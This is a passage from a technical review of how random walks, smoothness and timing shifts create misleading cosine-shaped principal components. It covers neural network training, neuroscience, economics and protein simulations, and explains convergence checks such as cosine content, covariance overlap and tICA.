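The 2 inside the cosine is an error. With α = 0 the formula should reduce to the one for a random walk, 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/n)), but the extra 2 makes the leading eigenvalues four times too small. It probably comes from replacing the chain with a ring. The authors report close agreement with simulations of 3,000 steps in 30,000 dimensions, so the slip may be confined to the printed formula. With πk/n restored, the leading eigenvalues are approximately

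1/[α² + (1 − α)π²k²/n²].

This is also an approximation, because the restoring force slightly changes the waves near the ends of the run. When k is well below nα/π, the constant α² dominates and the components have similar variances. When k is well above it, the variances fall as 1/k², as in a random walk. For 1,000 steps and α = 0.01, the transition occurs at about the third component, and PC1 explains only about a fifth of the variance.

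The shapes persist for longer. In Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves were almost identical to those of a random walk for α = 0.0001 and first deviated visibly for α = 0.001. For α = 0.1 the Lissajous curves were unrecognisable, partly because components with similar variances mix easily.

A process that starts far outside the shell is instead pulled inwards along a fixed direction, quickly at first and more slowly later. This motion is directed, but it can also resemble a cosine. The cosine content of the decay is 0.97 if the distance shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) over the run, and still 0.84 if it shrinks by a factor of e³ (about 20).

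Economists also work with both pure random walks and series that are weakly pulled towards an average. In *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) studied eigenvalues for mixtures of such series and warned that spurious relationships are a serious problem in these mixtures.

### Why flat directions dominate

In a real system, the restoring force is stronger in some directions than in others. In gradient descent near a minimum, α is the learning rate times the curvature, which measures how steeply the error rises away from the minimum. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein group directions with similar curvature and treat each group as a separate Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The trajectory soon stops spreading in the strongly curved directions but keeps diffusing in the weakly curved ones, which therefore dominate the PCA after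 enough steps.

A small fraction of flat directions can be enough to produce the familiar cosines. Over 1,000 steps, a direction with no curvature has about 32 times the variance of one with α = 0.1, if the noise is equally strong in both. If 3% of the directions were flat and the rest had α = 0.1, the flat ones would account for about half the total variance.

If the motion near a minimum is mostly noise, the weights vary most in the directions that affect the error least. A large share of variance would then suggest that training does little to constrain the weights in that direction. This argument assumes that the noise does not depend on curvature, but in real training it may well do so. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that the noise changes with the position of the weights.

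The size of the steps can also change. In one experiment, a linear model with 10,000 weights was trained on synthetic data, and its steps shrank exponentially as it approached the solution. A random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate gave very similar plots, with long tails from the large early steps.

A random-walk null can allow for uneven steps by using the measured step lengths. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text for language models, shuffles the lengths of a trajectory's steps, gives each step a random direction, and sums them. It then counts the components needed to explain 99% of the variance. For models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real trajectories needed 82% to 89% as many components as the random ones, so a random walk with a little extra smoothing could account for much of their low dimensionality.

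For a model with 8 billion parameters, the real trajectory needed 83 of a possible 4,096 components, more than the null. *Progressive Cramming* takes the excess as a sign of additional organised structure. That may be right, but a restoring force also spreads the variance over more components, even without such structure. Shuffling also removes any tendency for the large steps to come first, which can affect the count.

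### Smooth data and phantom oscillations

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that smoothness alone can produce the waves, even when nothing diffuses, and that small shifts in time or space can too. Phantom oscillations are components that oscillate although the data do not. They can appear in time series, spatial maps and other data recorded along a continuum, which includes most of what neuroscientists measure. Carroll and colleagues credit Shinn and Hess with the continuous-time version of the random-walk result.

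The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* explains the effect of smoothness through the covariances between time points. If the data's statistical properties stay the same throughout the recording, the covariance between two moments depends only on the gap between them. Each row of the covariance matrix is then the row above shifted by one place. Shifting a sine or cosine wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so away from the ends of the recording these waves are close to the matrix's eigenvectors. The eigenvalues are the variances at each frequency. In smooth data most of the variance is at low frequencies, so the slowest waves are the first principal components.

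*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, compares PCA of smooth data to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and discards fast ones. Many different signals look alike after such a filter, and many different datasets likewise have nearly the same leading components. The commentary's spatial example is photographs of natural scenes, in which neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness. PCA of many such photographs gives wave patterns, whatever the photographs show.

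If many unrelated series of pure noise are each smoothed with a moving average a tenth as long as the recording, the expected components are still waves. But PC1 holds only roughly 10% of the variance, compared with 61% for a random walk, and the next several components hold nearly as much as PC1. For PC1 to dominate, correlations within each series must last about as long as the recording.

More data help when correlations over time are shorter-lived. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulated 100 unrelated economic variables, some of which wandered without returning to an average. With 100 observations, the first three components seemed to explain 38% of the variance. The paper then kept only the cyclical part of each variable, in which values more than a fixed time apart are uncorrelated. A standard criterion correctly found no common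 factors in these cyclical parts, but only with 600 or more observations.

Small shifts work differently from smoothness. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped pulse z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ and a small shift in time τᵢ. The response of neuron i is approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the pulse. One pulse has become two patterns. PC1 looks like the pulse, and PC2 looks like its slope, which swings up and then down. The next term in the approximation adds a third pattern with one more swing. If the shifts are unrelated to the strengths and typically half as large as the width of the pulse (its standard deviation), PC2 has about an eighth of the variance of PC1.

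The same paper reports that its own data, from animals doing a working-memory task, may contain this artifact. The second and third components related to the animals' decisions closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The neurons were recorded in different sessions, and the timing of such responses inevitably varies between sessions.

Shinn found that ordinary cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations, and proposed procedures that do. Cross-validation fails because the held-out data are just as smooth as the rest and contain the same waves, much as held-out distances misled the influenza researchers. The mechanism suggests two checks. One is to analyse half of the recording, since a real oscillation keeps its period while a phantom one's period shortens to fit the smaller window. The other is to run the same analysis on artificial noise with the same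 smoothness and see which features still appear.

Dyer and Kording note that jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotations in neural activity, can find rotations that do not exist. Neither they nor the evidence they cite supports simply switching to a more elaborate method.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) checks its components against the known signature of the artifact, in which each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper trains a network to predict properties of atomic nuclei and applies PCA to the vectors the network uses to represent the number of protons. The leading components separate even numbers from odd ones. This is good evidence that the network learned something, because smoothness would make neighbouring numbers similar, and an even–odd split makes them different. The paper also points to periodic patterns in the same components,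 which are weaker evidence because phantom oscillations are periodic too.

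## How protein researchers found the artifact and measured it

In many protein simulations of the 1990s, PC1 followed a half cosine from one extreme to the other, crossing over halfway through the run. The curve changes slowly near its ends and quickly in the middle, so it is easily mistaken for a protein's move from one stable state to another.

A histogram of PC1 strengthens this impression. If its range is divided into ten equal bins, each end bin contains 20% of the snapshots and each of the two middle bins only 6%. Researchers often convert such a histogram into a free energy, F = −kT ln ρ, where ρ is the fraction of snapshots near a given value and kT is the thermal energy scale. Values that the protein visits often appear as valleys. A perfect half cosine gives two valleys with a barrier of about 1.2 kT between them, even if the protein has no separate states.

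Palma and Pierdominici-Sottile (2024), in *Fortuitous Correlations in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, reproduced this error in a system with a known answer. They simulated 100 independent coordinates, each pulled towards a single centre, so the system had only one stable state. In single runs of 4,000 steps, the histograms of the first components typically had more than one peak. When they joined many runs and analysed them together, the extra peaks disappeared and left the correct bell curves. Similarly, for human serum albumin, a blood protein, the histogram of PC1 was far from a bell curve in a single run of 10 nanoseconds and close to one when they combined 100 runs.

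The false peaks also affect which motions researchers regard as important. One method for choosing a protein's essential subspace keeps the components whose histograms are not bell-shaped. In a short run, this method tends to select the directions that the simulation has sampled worst.

### Early warnings about short simulations

In the 1993 lysozyme study, every motion that had not settled by the end of the run was among the first ten directions, which was an early warning. Balsera, Wriggers and colleagues (1996), in *Principal component analysis and long time protein dynamics*, challenged the hope that PCA of a short run could identify a protein's slow motions and so help predict its behaviour over longer times. They simulated G-actin, the protein that assembles into some of the cell's filaments, and also analysed a simple model that PCA can in principle recover exactly. In both cases,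 the sampling errors of a finite run prevented PCA from finding usable slow motions.

Saving more snapshots does not help with this problem, because a one-nanosecond run contains roughly one independent observation of a motion with a correlation time of one nanosecond.

Amadei, de Groot and colleagues were more optimistic in *A Kinetic Model for the Internal Motions of Proteins* (1999). They simulated the B1 domain of protein G, a small bacterial protein domain, for 1.2 nanoseconds and compared the principal directions of the two halves of the run. The first ten directions from each half had an overlap of 0.65, where 1 means that both sets span the same space. Ten random directions in a protein of this size would score about 0.06. Amadei and colleagues concluded that a few hundred picoseconds are enough to define the subspace approximately, although the individual directions need longer.

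The score is good evidence that the protein moves more easily in some directions than in others, but other results in the same paper are reasons to distrust the time courses. Amadei and colleagues started many short simulations from nearly the same position and measured how far the protein moved along the first three directions. After the first few picoseconds, the average squared distance grew in proportion to time, as in a random walk, for as long as they followed it. They described the protein as hopping between many small energy wells on a "basically flat" free-energy surface, and a system that wanders over a flat surface produces cosine-shaped time courses.

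### Hess's explanation

In *Similarities between principal components of protein dynamics and random diffusion* (2000), Berk Hess derived the cosines that random diffusion produces and pointed out the same shapes in published protein simulations and in his own. As Palma and Pierdominici-Sottile recount, he suggested that these simulations had been too short for the forces that limit the protein's largest motions to take effect. The cosines disappeared when a protein stayed in one energy well for a relatively long time.

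Hess also found that the eigenvalues of a random walk fall off rapidly, much as they do in protein simulations. Palma and Pierdominici-Sottile consider this the more worrying result and note that it received less discussion. The main statistical argument for an essential subspace had been that a few directions account for most of the motion, which is also true of random diffusion. By this standard, a long random walk would have a smaller essential subspace than a real protein, since it needs only six directions to account for 90% of the motion, compared with 20 in the 1993 simulation of lysozyme.

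Hess's explanation covers runs too short for the restoring forces to take effect. Palma and Pierdominici-Sottile showed that a run can be long enough for these forces to take effect and still be much too short for PCA. In their simplest model, all 100 coordinates have the same restoring force, so no direction should vary more than another. Averaged over many runs, the squared distance from the centre reached its final value after about 250 steps. After 1,000 steps, however, the largest eigenvalues of a single run were still typically 5 to 15 times too large.

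Eighteen years after Hess, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived the same cosines for neural networks, apparently without knowing of his work.

### Definition of cosine content

Hess's measure of the artifact is the cosine content. For the ith component pᵢ(t) of a run of length T, the GROMACS manual defines it as

(2/T) · (∫ cos(iπt/T) pᵢ(t) dt)² / ∫ pᵢ(t)² dt,

with both integrals running from 0 to T. PC1 is thus compared with a half cosine, PC2 with a full cosine, and so on. Squaring the first integral makes the arbitrary sign of the component irrelevant, and dividing by the second makes its size irrelevant.

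For n equally spaced snapshots, sums replace the integrals and n replaces T. Suppose PC1 has the values 1, 1, −1, −1 at four snapshots, representing a sudden change of state halfway through the run. The half cosine at these points is 0.924, 0.383, −0.383, −0.924. Multiplying the corresponding values and adding the products gives 2.61, whose square is 6.83. Multiplying 6.83 by 2/4 and dividing by 4, the sum of the squared PC1 values, gives a cosine content of 0.85.

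| PC1 at four snapshots | Type of motion | Cosine content |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1, −3 | Steady movement | 0.99 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | One permanent jump | 0.85 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | Repeated jumps | 0.15 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | One excursion and return | 0 |

A high cosine content does not prove random diffusion, because a transition between two real states also produces a high value (second row). Nor does a low value prove good sampling. In the last row the cosine content is exactly zero, although the system left its first state once and came back once, which is far too little to estimate how much time it spends in each state.

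With many snapshots, the cosine content of a single permanent jump depends on when it happens. If the jump comes after a fraction f of the run, the integrals give

2 sin²(πf)/(π²f(1 − f)).

| Time of the jump, as a share of the run | 50% | 35% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine content of PC1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The values are the same for a jump equally close to the end of the run. In each case the change happens once during the simulation and never reverses, so the transition is equally poorly sampled throughout the table, although the cosine content varies by a factor of eight.

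### Cosine content and the length of the run

When restoring forces hold a protein near one shape, its cosine content generally falls as the run gets longer, but it varies widely from run to run. Suppose one motion is so large that PC1 always follows it, and its autocorrelation falls by a factor of e over a time τ. In a run of length T, much longer than τ, the expected cosine content is about 2τ/T, and the standard deviation is about 1.4 times that value. Better force calculations would not remove this scatter, because it is a property of the measure itself.

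A single low cosine content is weak evidence that a run has sampled a motion well. A run ten times as long as τ contains only about five independent observations of the motion, yet the cosine content of such runs averages about 0.15 and is below 0.1 in roughly half of them. Five observations are too few to estimate the spread of the motion precisely, and a researcher who relied on cosine content alone could easily miss this.

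In *Convergence of sampling in protein simulations* (2002), Hess concluded that cosine content is a good indicator of bad sampling. The claim is deliberately limited to bad sampling. A value near 1 shows that sampling along a component is far from converged, whether the cause is diffusion, drift or a single transition. Sampling can still be poor when the value is near 0, which shows only that the component does not resemble one particular cosine. The protein may have made an excursion and returned, or it may have settled quickly into one state and never reached another, equally important one.

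Users of the measure often miss this asymmetry. In *What is an acceptable cosine content values?* (2012), a thread on the GROMACS mailing list, a user asked whether a value of 0.3 for PC1 would justify claiming that a simulation had converged. Tsjerk Wassenaar, a simulation researcher at the University of Groningen, answered that it would show only that the cosine content was low. He added that the value may well rise as a simulation gets longer, because the protein can move into a region it has not visited before.

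### What a high value means

Researchers disagree about what a high cosine content means. According to the GROMACS manual, values close to 1 for the first few components mean that the largest fluctuations come from random diffusion and are not connected with the potential, the energy landscape that holds the protein in shape. Wassenaar (2015), in *Cosine content of an eigenvector in PCA after 100ns still 0.9*, gave a broader interpretation. A user had simulated a protein for 500 nanoseconds and analysed the last 100. The cosine content was about 0.9 for PC1 and low for the other nine components, and the user was sure the system had reached equilibrium.

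Wassenaar replied that a high cosine content for PC1 shows net one-way movement during the period analysed. The protein might have changed shape, perhaps as part of its normal equilibrium behaviour, and not yet changed back. The movement could also be an error, because simulation software lets a molecule leave one side of the box and re-enter on the other, which can split the molecule in the recorded coordinates. Wassenaar called cosine content "a rather nonsensical parameter" but still treated the 0.9 as evidence that the system was not in equilibrium.

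Steady movement scores 0.99 and a jump halfway through scores 0.81, which supports this broader interpretation. The other components can help narrow down the cause. In free diffusion over many dimensions, PC2 and PC3 should closely follow their own cosines. Low scores for these components, as in this user's simulation, suggest one directed change while the rest of the protein moves within limits. They are evidence against free diffusion in many dimensions, although Wassenaar dismissed them as meaningless. They don't show whether the simulation has converged.

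A principal direction with a high cosine content can still be meaningful. Cosine content depends only on the time course, and a protein can diffuse freely for the duration of a run along directions in which its structure moves easily. For example, a hinge that bends easily may do so for several nanoseconds. PC1 would then resemble a cosine, its share of the variance would be unreliable, and its apparent states would be false, but the direction could still describe the bending of the hinge. The halves of the protein G simulation shared much of their leading subspace even though the motion within it was diffusive. To test whether a direction is real, researchers have to compare directions from different parts of a simulation or, preferably, from independent simulations.

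Palese (2015), in *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis*, tested the stronger claim that protein motion over short times is essentially noise. Palese ran a series of short simulations, designed to have high cosine content, of apoCox17, a protein that carries copper inside mitochondria. Random matrix theory predicts what the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix look like when the correlations arise by chance from limited data. Palese used it to separate chance correlations from those that reflect the protein itself, and found some that reflect the protein. Palese concluded that the protein's motion was not simply a random walk, or Brownian motion, even when the leading components were cosine-shaped.

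This is a useful correction to the view that cosine-shaped components contain only noise, but it does not make their time courses reliable. Chemical bonds and close packing make neighbouring atoms move together, so even a protein's random steps are correlated across atoms. A random walk with such correlated steps still has cosine-shaped components if the steps spread over enough directions. The correlations may be real even if the simulation is too short to show how far the protein moves or which states it prefers.

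The baseline also matters in these tests. The standard predictions of random matrix theory assume that snapshots are independent, but those from a random walk are not. The walk produces large eigenvalues that such a baseline would classify as signal, the same failure that Onatski and Wang found in economics. Large eigenvalues can be taken as proof of real correlations between atoms only if the baseline accounts for this dependence between snapshots.

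### Thresholds in current use

GROMACS calculates cosine content in three steps. First, gmx covar builds the covariance matrix and finds its eigenvectors. Then gmx anaeig projects the trajectory onto them, and gmx analyze compares each resulting projection with the corresponding cosine. Because the calculation takes little extra work after a PCA, many authors report the result, often with a threshold for acceptable values.

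The thresholds vary widely. In Lemkul (2012), *cosine content and nonconverged trajectory*, a user asks whether a high value means 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7, and the reply refers to earlier discussions without giving a number. In a later thread, another user recommended analysing increasingly long stretches from the start of the simulation until the first three components had each dropped below 0.5 at least once. Because cosine content scatters so widely, anyone following this rule is likely to stop at a value that is low by chance. Wassenaar (2013), in *regarding the cosine content analysis*, called inferring equilibration in this way "blatantly fooling yourself". He argued that a low value early on does not mean that the protein has stopped relaxing, because one motion may have to finish before another can begin, as when a protein has to bend before it can rotate.

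Wassenaar suggested instead working backwards from the end of the simulation and checking that the stretch to be analyzed does not have high values. Passing this check gives some reason to think that the protein was in a local equilibrium during that stretch, but it does not show that the protein had visited all its important states.

Mattiotti, Nanna and colleagues (2025) used a cosine content threshold of 0.7 in *Structural Implications of Missense Point Mutations in Shwachman–Bodian–Diamond Syndrome Protein (SBDS)*. They simulated the normal protein and 12 mutants, each from an open and a closed starting shape, for 500 nanoseconds per run. They plotted how far each protein had moved from its starting structure and judged that all the systems had reached equilibrium after 100 nanoseconds. However, one mutant seemed to shift to a more stable shape at around 200 nanoseconds. Its cosine content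 was below 0.7, which they took as support for treating 100 to 500 nanoseconds as equilibrated.

Mattiotti and colleagues credit the threshold to Hess, but his 2002 paper does not set one. A more likely source is MDAnalysis, the Python library they used for the calculation. According to its documentation, values close to 1 indicate a lack of convergence and values below 0.7 allow no conclusion. On that reading, a value below the threshold does not show that a simulation has converged. The shift at 200 nanoseconds, for example, comes a quarter of the way through the period from 100 to 500 nanoseconds, and a single permanent jump at that point would have a cosine content of only 0.54.

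Other authors use cosine content to choose which components to plot. *Deciphering the structural consequences of R83 and R152 methylation on DNA polymerase*, a study of a DNA-repair enzyme, examined the first 20 components and based its free-energy landscape on two whose cosine content was 0.1 or less.

Stricter thresholds exclude more of the obvious failures. A single permanent jump has a cosine content below 0.1 only if it happens in roughly the first or last 5% of the run. But searching through 20 components for two low values is a weak test, because low values are common even in poorly sampled simulations. In the 2012 thread, the user's PC1 had a cosine content of 0.60, and four of the next seven components were below 0.1. A landscape plotted from two of those four would have looked acceptable but left out the protein's largest motion, the one that most needed more simulation. The landscape's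 thermodynamic meaning would also be doubtful, because an incomplete motion along PC1 can affect how the protein moves along the other components.

*Mapping the Interactions Among Class IIa Histone Deacetylases and Myocyte Enhancer Factor* sets no numerical threshold and accepts averages "sufficiently lower than 1". The study concerns pairs of proteins that bind to each other and help control which genes are active. Where PC1 had a comparatively high value, the researchers removed the loose ends of the protein chains, which lie away from the binding site, and recalculated the values, which fell. Removing the ends is reasonable if the question concerns only the binding site, since a loose end can drift for a long time without affecting it. But the researchers removed them because the values were high, so the lower values are weaker support for convergence than if the ends had been left out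 from the start.

*Non-Classical Binding Mechanisms of Ferrocene-Modified Imatinib and Nilotinib Analogues in BCR-ABL1 Kinase*, a study of possible drugs against an enzyme that drives some leukaemias, has a stronger design. It used three independent 500-nanosecond simulations and judged whether they agreed using cosine content alongside PCA. If the protein settles into a different state in each run and stays there, the cosine content can be low in all three, but comparing the runs will reveal the difference.

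## Comparing independent simulations, and the same artifact in time-lagged analysis

Researchers test whether a principal direction would recur by running PCA on two stretches of simulation, from the same run or separate runs, and measuring how well the results agree.

### Two measures of agreement

Subspace overlap compares two sets of leading directions. If one analysis gives the directions v₁, …, vₙ and the other gives w₁, …, wₘ, all of length one, then

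overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where i runs from 1 to n and j from 1 to m. The overlap is 1 when every v lies in the space spanned by the w's, and 0 when the two sets are perpendicular. Comparing whole sets makes sense because two runs can find the same plane and still choose different axes within it. In d dimensions, two random sets have an average overlap of m/d, which is the baseline for judging any result.

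Many papers compare sets of equal size using the square root of this overlap, called the root-mean-square inner product. Hayward (2023), in *A Retrospective on the Development of Methods for the Analysis*, presents it as a direct measure of a subspace's stability. Taking the root makes agreement look better. The overlap of 0.65 between the two halves of the protein G simulation becomes 0.81, and the 0.06 expected by chance becomes 0.24.

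Both versions count every direction in the set equally, however little the protein moves along it. Hess's covariance overlap gives more weight to directions with more variance. For two covariance matrices A and B, it is

s = 1 − √( tr[(√A − √B)²] / (tr A + tr B) ).

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which for a covariance matrix is the total variance. √A is the matrix that gives A when multiplied by itself. It has the same eigenvectors as A, and its eigenvalues are the square roots of A's. According to the GROMACS manual, s is 1 only if the two matrices are identical, and 0 if the two runs sampled perpendicular spaces.

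A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose run A has a variance of 1.21 horizontally and 1.00 vertically, and run B has the reverse. Plotted as clouds of points, the runs would look almost the same. But the first direction is horizontal in A and vertical in B, so the overlap of the first directions is 0. The diagonal entries are 1.1 and 1.0 for √A, and 1.0 and 1.1 for √B. Their differences are 0.1 and −0.1, the squares of which add up to 0.02. The total variance of both runs is 4.42, so the covariance overlap is s = 1 − √(0.02/4.42) ≈ 0.93.

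| Variances in run A | Variances in run B | Overlap of first directions | Covariance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.21 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 4.00, 0.04 | 0.04, 4.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1.21, 1.00 | 4.84, 4.00 | 1 | 0.55 |

In the second row the runs really move in different directions, and only the covariance overlap distinguishes this case from the harmless one in the first row. Including both directions in the subspace overlap would not help, because that overlap would then be 1 in every row.

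In the last row, run B moves in the same directions as run A but twice as far, and the covariance overlap falls to 0.55. A low covariance overlap can therefore mean that the directions differ or that one run moved farther.

### Halves, blocks and separate runs

The GROMACS manual recommends comparing the first and second halves of a simulation to check its leading directions. Researchers must fit both halves to the same reference structure, or a difference in orientation could look like a difference in motion.

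Agreement in such comparisons improved as simulations grew longer. Balsera and colleagues found poor agreement between the two 235-picosecond halves of a G-actin simulation. Hayward reports that a slightly later study of two other proteins found stable subspaces in 2-nanosecond runs, and that a much more recent study confirmed this with multiple runs of tens of nanoseconds.

Comparing halves works well for a free random walk, because its leading directions do not carry over from one half to the other.

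Comparing the two halves of a run is less reliable when something slow affects both. Suppose a protein has two equally common shapes, stays in each for an average of one microsecond, and moves easily along a different direction in each. About 90% of runs lasting 100 nanoseconds contain no switch, so their two halves agree on the easy direction of the starting shape. Two separate runs with randomly chosen starting shapes would begin in different shapes half the time, and their disagreement would then reveal the problem.

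If a motion's autocorrelation falls by a factor of e over a time τ, the correlation between its average positions in the two halves of the run is 0.94 when each half lasts τ/10, 0.54 when each lasts τ, and 0.06 when each lasts 10τ. The halves are therefore nearly independent only for motions much faster than the run, and those motions need checking least.

Separate runs can also share a bias. If they all start from the same crystal structure, they may all relax in the same direction at first, even if the atoms start with different random velocities. Runs from different starting structures are a better test.

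Researchers can also cut one run into blocks, calculate the average covariance overlap between a block and the whole run, and repeat this with longer blocks. The overlap always reaches 1 when the block is the whole run, so only how quickly it rises is informative. A fair baseline is the overlap for the same number of snapshots drawn at random from the whole run. If the overlap for blocks is much lower than this baseline, the protein takes longer than one block to explore the conformations the run covered.

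*Block Covariance Overlap Method and Convergence in Molecular Dynamics Simulation* (Romo and Grossfield, 2011) presents a convergence test of this type that does not require dividing the protein's motion into states beforehand. Using it, Romo and Grossfield found long correlation times even in simple systems, and they advise caution in interpreting simulations of large molecules. Comparing blocks still cannot reveal a state that the simulation never reached.

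### How far the directions settle in long runs

Lange and Grubmüller (2006) provide evidence from much longer simulations in *Can Principal Components Yield a Dimension Reduced Description of Protein Dynamics*. They simulated crambin, a small and fairly rigid protein of 46 amino acids, for 450 nanoseconds. They also analysed a 200-nanosecond simulation of T4 lysozyme, which has 164 amino acids and opens and closes around its active site.

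They ran PCA on short fragments of each simulation and kept the leading directions. For every snapshot of the full run, they calculated how much of its squared distance from the average structure lay along those directions, then averaged over all snapshots. The last column of the table gives the average for the same number of random directions.

| Protein and atoms analysed | Directions kept | Fragment length | Motion captured | By chance |
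|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crambin, one carbon per amino acid | 14 of 138 | 1 ns | 67% | 10% |
| Crambin, one carbon per amino acid | 9 of 138 | 5 ns | 54% | 7% |
| Crambin, all atoms except hydrogen | 60 of 981 | 5 ns | 72% | 6% |
| T4 lysozyme, one carbon per amino acid | 30 of 492 | 5 ns | 84% | 6% |

The 67% in the first row is 86% of the most that any fragment's 14 directions could capture, even though that row's fragment is less than 1/400 as long as the full run.

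Lange and Grubmüller repeated the analysis on a random walk of 200,000 steps in 200 dimensions. Fragments described the full walk very poorly unless they contained more than half of it. The proteins therefore differ clearly from a walk that moves equally easily in every direction. This is an easy test to pass, however, because a protein's steps favour some directions even while it is diffusing. A random walk confined to 30 of 492 directions would score 100% from almost any fragment with more than 30 snapshots, even if nothing limited how far it went.

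A test against experimental data is more convincing, because those data do not include the fragments. Lange and Grubmüller used 38 crystal structures of T4 lysozyme, some open and some closed. The fragments' directions described these structures about as well as they described the simulation, and fragments longer than 20 nanoseconds did only slightly better on the simulation. Each of the two simulations covered at least three distinct regions, while most fragments shorter than 50 nanoseconds covered only one. The protein's motion within one region therefore gave considerable information about the directions leading to the others.

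Individual directions were much less stable. Lange and Grubmüller found that they changed considerably between separate stretches of the same run. With stretches of 500 picoseconds, even the first 50 directions agreed poorly, much as Balsera and colleagues had found. With stretches of 100 nanoseconds, the directions agreed far better, though still not one to one.

Lange and Grubmüller suggest that the directions of fast, stiff motions converge first because a short run samples these motions many times. Once the stiff directions are known, the remaining directions must contain the slow motions, even if the run is too short to determine each slow axis.

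A model of slow motion therefore needs dozens of directions. For T4 lysozyme, 30 directions from 5 nanoseconds reproduced the structures with an average error of less than one ångström, about the accuracy of a good crystal structure. With five directions, the error was as large as four ångströms. Structures far from the average were the hardest to describe, and they may well be the most interesting. Lange and Grubmüller also expect mapping the free energy within such a subspace to take much longer than finding the subspace.

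Researchers often have only a short run. Lange and Grubmüller therefore ran PCA on one fragment, measured how well its directions described the next fragment of equal length, and compared this score with the score on the full run. The two scores had a correlation of 0.98, and the score on the next fragment predicted the score on the full run with a typical error of 0.04. This is encouraging, but pooling results for different numbers of directions strengthens the correlation, because both scores tend to rise as researchers keep more directions. The full run is also an imperfect standard, because it may have missed important states.

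Large motions are not necessarily slow. Lange and Grubmüller recorded 100 picoseconds of crambin at very short intervals and measured the frequencies in each component. PC1 mixed slow motion with fast vibrations of around 20 cycles per picosecond when they analysed one carbon atom per amino acid, but contained only frequencies below 5 cycles per picosecond when they included all atoms except hydrogen. They explain that leaving out atoms projects part of a fast motion onto the slow directions, where PCA can no longer separate it. Including more atoms separates the vibrations, but a 100-picosecond run is too short to show whether PCA also ranks motions lasting nanoseconds or longer by slowness.

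### Looking for the slowest motions

Time-lagged independent component analysis (tICA) ranks directions by slowness instead of size. Let x(t) be the centred position at time t, and let y(t) = v · x(t) be its projection onto a direction v. For a chosen lag τ, tICA finds the direction with the highest autocorrelation,

⟨y(t) y(t + τ)⟩ / ⟨y(t)²⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the run. Let C(τ) be the matrix of average products between each coordinate at time t and each coordinate at time t + τ, so that C(0) is the covariance matrix. The directions are then the solutions of

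C(τ)v = λC(0)v,

and λ is the autocorrelation of the projection. For example, suppose one motion has a variance of 100 and an autocorrelation of 0.2, while an unrelated motion has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.9. PCA puts the first motion on top, and tICA puts the second on top.

Protein researchers widely use tICA to prepare Markov models, which describe a protein as jumping between a limited number of states with fixed probabilities. Schultze and Grubmüller (2021) showed in *Time-Lagged Independent Component Analysis of Random Walks and Protein Dynamics* that random walks produce cosines in tICA too, even though it uses the time order that PCA ignores.

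tICA returns the cosines in the same order as PCA because cosines with fewer half-periods change more slowly. Over n snapshots, a cosine with k half-periods has an autocorrelation of about cos(πkτ/n) at lag τ, when the lag is short compared with the run. With 1,000 snapshots and a lag of 50, this gives 0.99, 0.95 and 0.89 for the first three cosines.

These high values can also suggest slow processes that do not exist. Researchers often convert λ into a relaxation time, −τ/ln λ. For the half cosine in this example, that time is about 4,000 steps, four times the length of the run. In a run twice as long, the same lag would give a relaxation time about four times as long.

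### Sudden changes with the lag

At longer lags, tICA behaves very differently from PCA. Schultze and Grubmüller simulated 20,000 random walks of 1,000 steps in 50 dimensions and calculated the expected projections. At short lags, the first two projections were a half cosine and a full cosine. From a lag of about 90 steps, faster waves began to replace the second projection, and beyond 150 steps they replaced the first too.

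This happens because the autocorrelation of the half cosine falls as the lag grows, while that of a wave with a period equal to the lag rises. A perfect wave of this kind would repeat exactly after one lag, so its autocorrelation would be 1. Projections of a 50-dimensional walk can only approximate such a wave, but the approximation improves as the lag and the period get longer. When the wave's autocorrelation exceeds that of the half cosine, the wave abruptly replaces the half cosine as the leading projection.

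With more dimensions, the approximation improves and the swap happens at a shorter lag. In simulations by Schultze and Grubmüller, this lag was roughly proportional to n/√d for long walks with many dimensions, but they did not find a proof.

A finite run gives a C(τ) that is not symmetric, and the shape of the projections depends on which of two slightly different methods researchers use to correct this. The more popular method calculates the variance only from the pairs of snapshots that enter C(τ), and it gives the cosines described above. The other uses the variance of the whole run, and at short lags its first projection is a full sine wave. When checked against a half cosine, this wave has a cosine content of 0.72, which is fairly high but not close to 1.

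### Two proteins simulated for a microsecond

Schultze and Grubmüller compared these patterns with one-microsecond simulations of a protein with 330 amino acids and a protein fragment with 34. Each simulation was about a thousand times as long as the 1993 lysozyme simulation.

The large protein's projections closely resembled those of a 40-dimensional random walk, including the abrupt changes as the lag increased. Schultze and Grubmüller chose 40 dimensions because other numbers matched less well, so part of the resemblance comes from fitting. But with only that number adjusted, the random walk matched the protein at many lags, which is harder to dismiss as coincidence. They suggest using the best-matching number of dimensions to estimate a simulation's effective dimension, although they leave that term's exact definition open.

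The large protein's projections also contained apparent clusters of points, which researchers might interpret as stable states. The random walk had similar clusters at the same lags, although it has no stable states.

The small protein did not resemble a random walk. Its projections formed three clusters, which Schultze and Grubmüller think may be real states. A microsecond was apparently long enough for this protein to explore at least part of its energy landscape. With only one run of each protein, it is unclear whether size or flexibility explains the difference.

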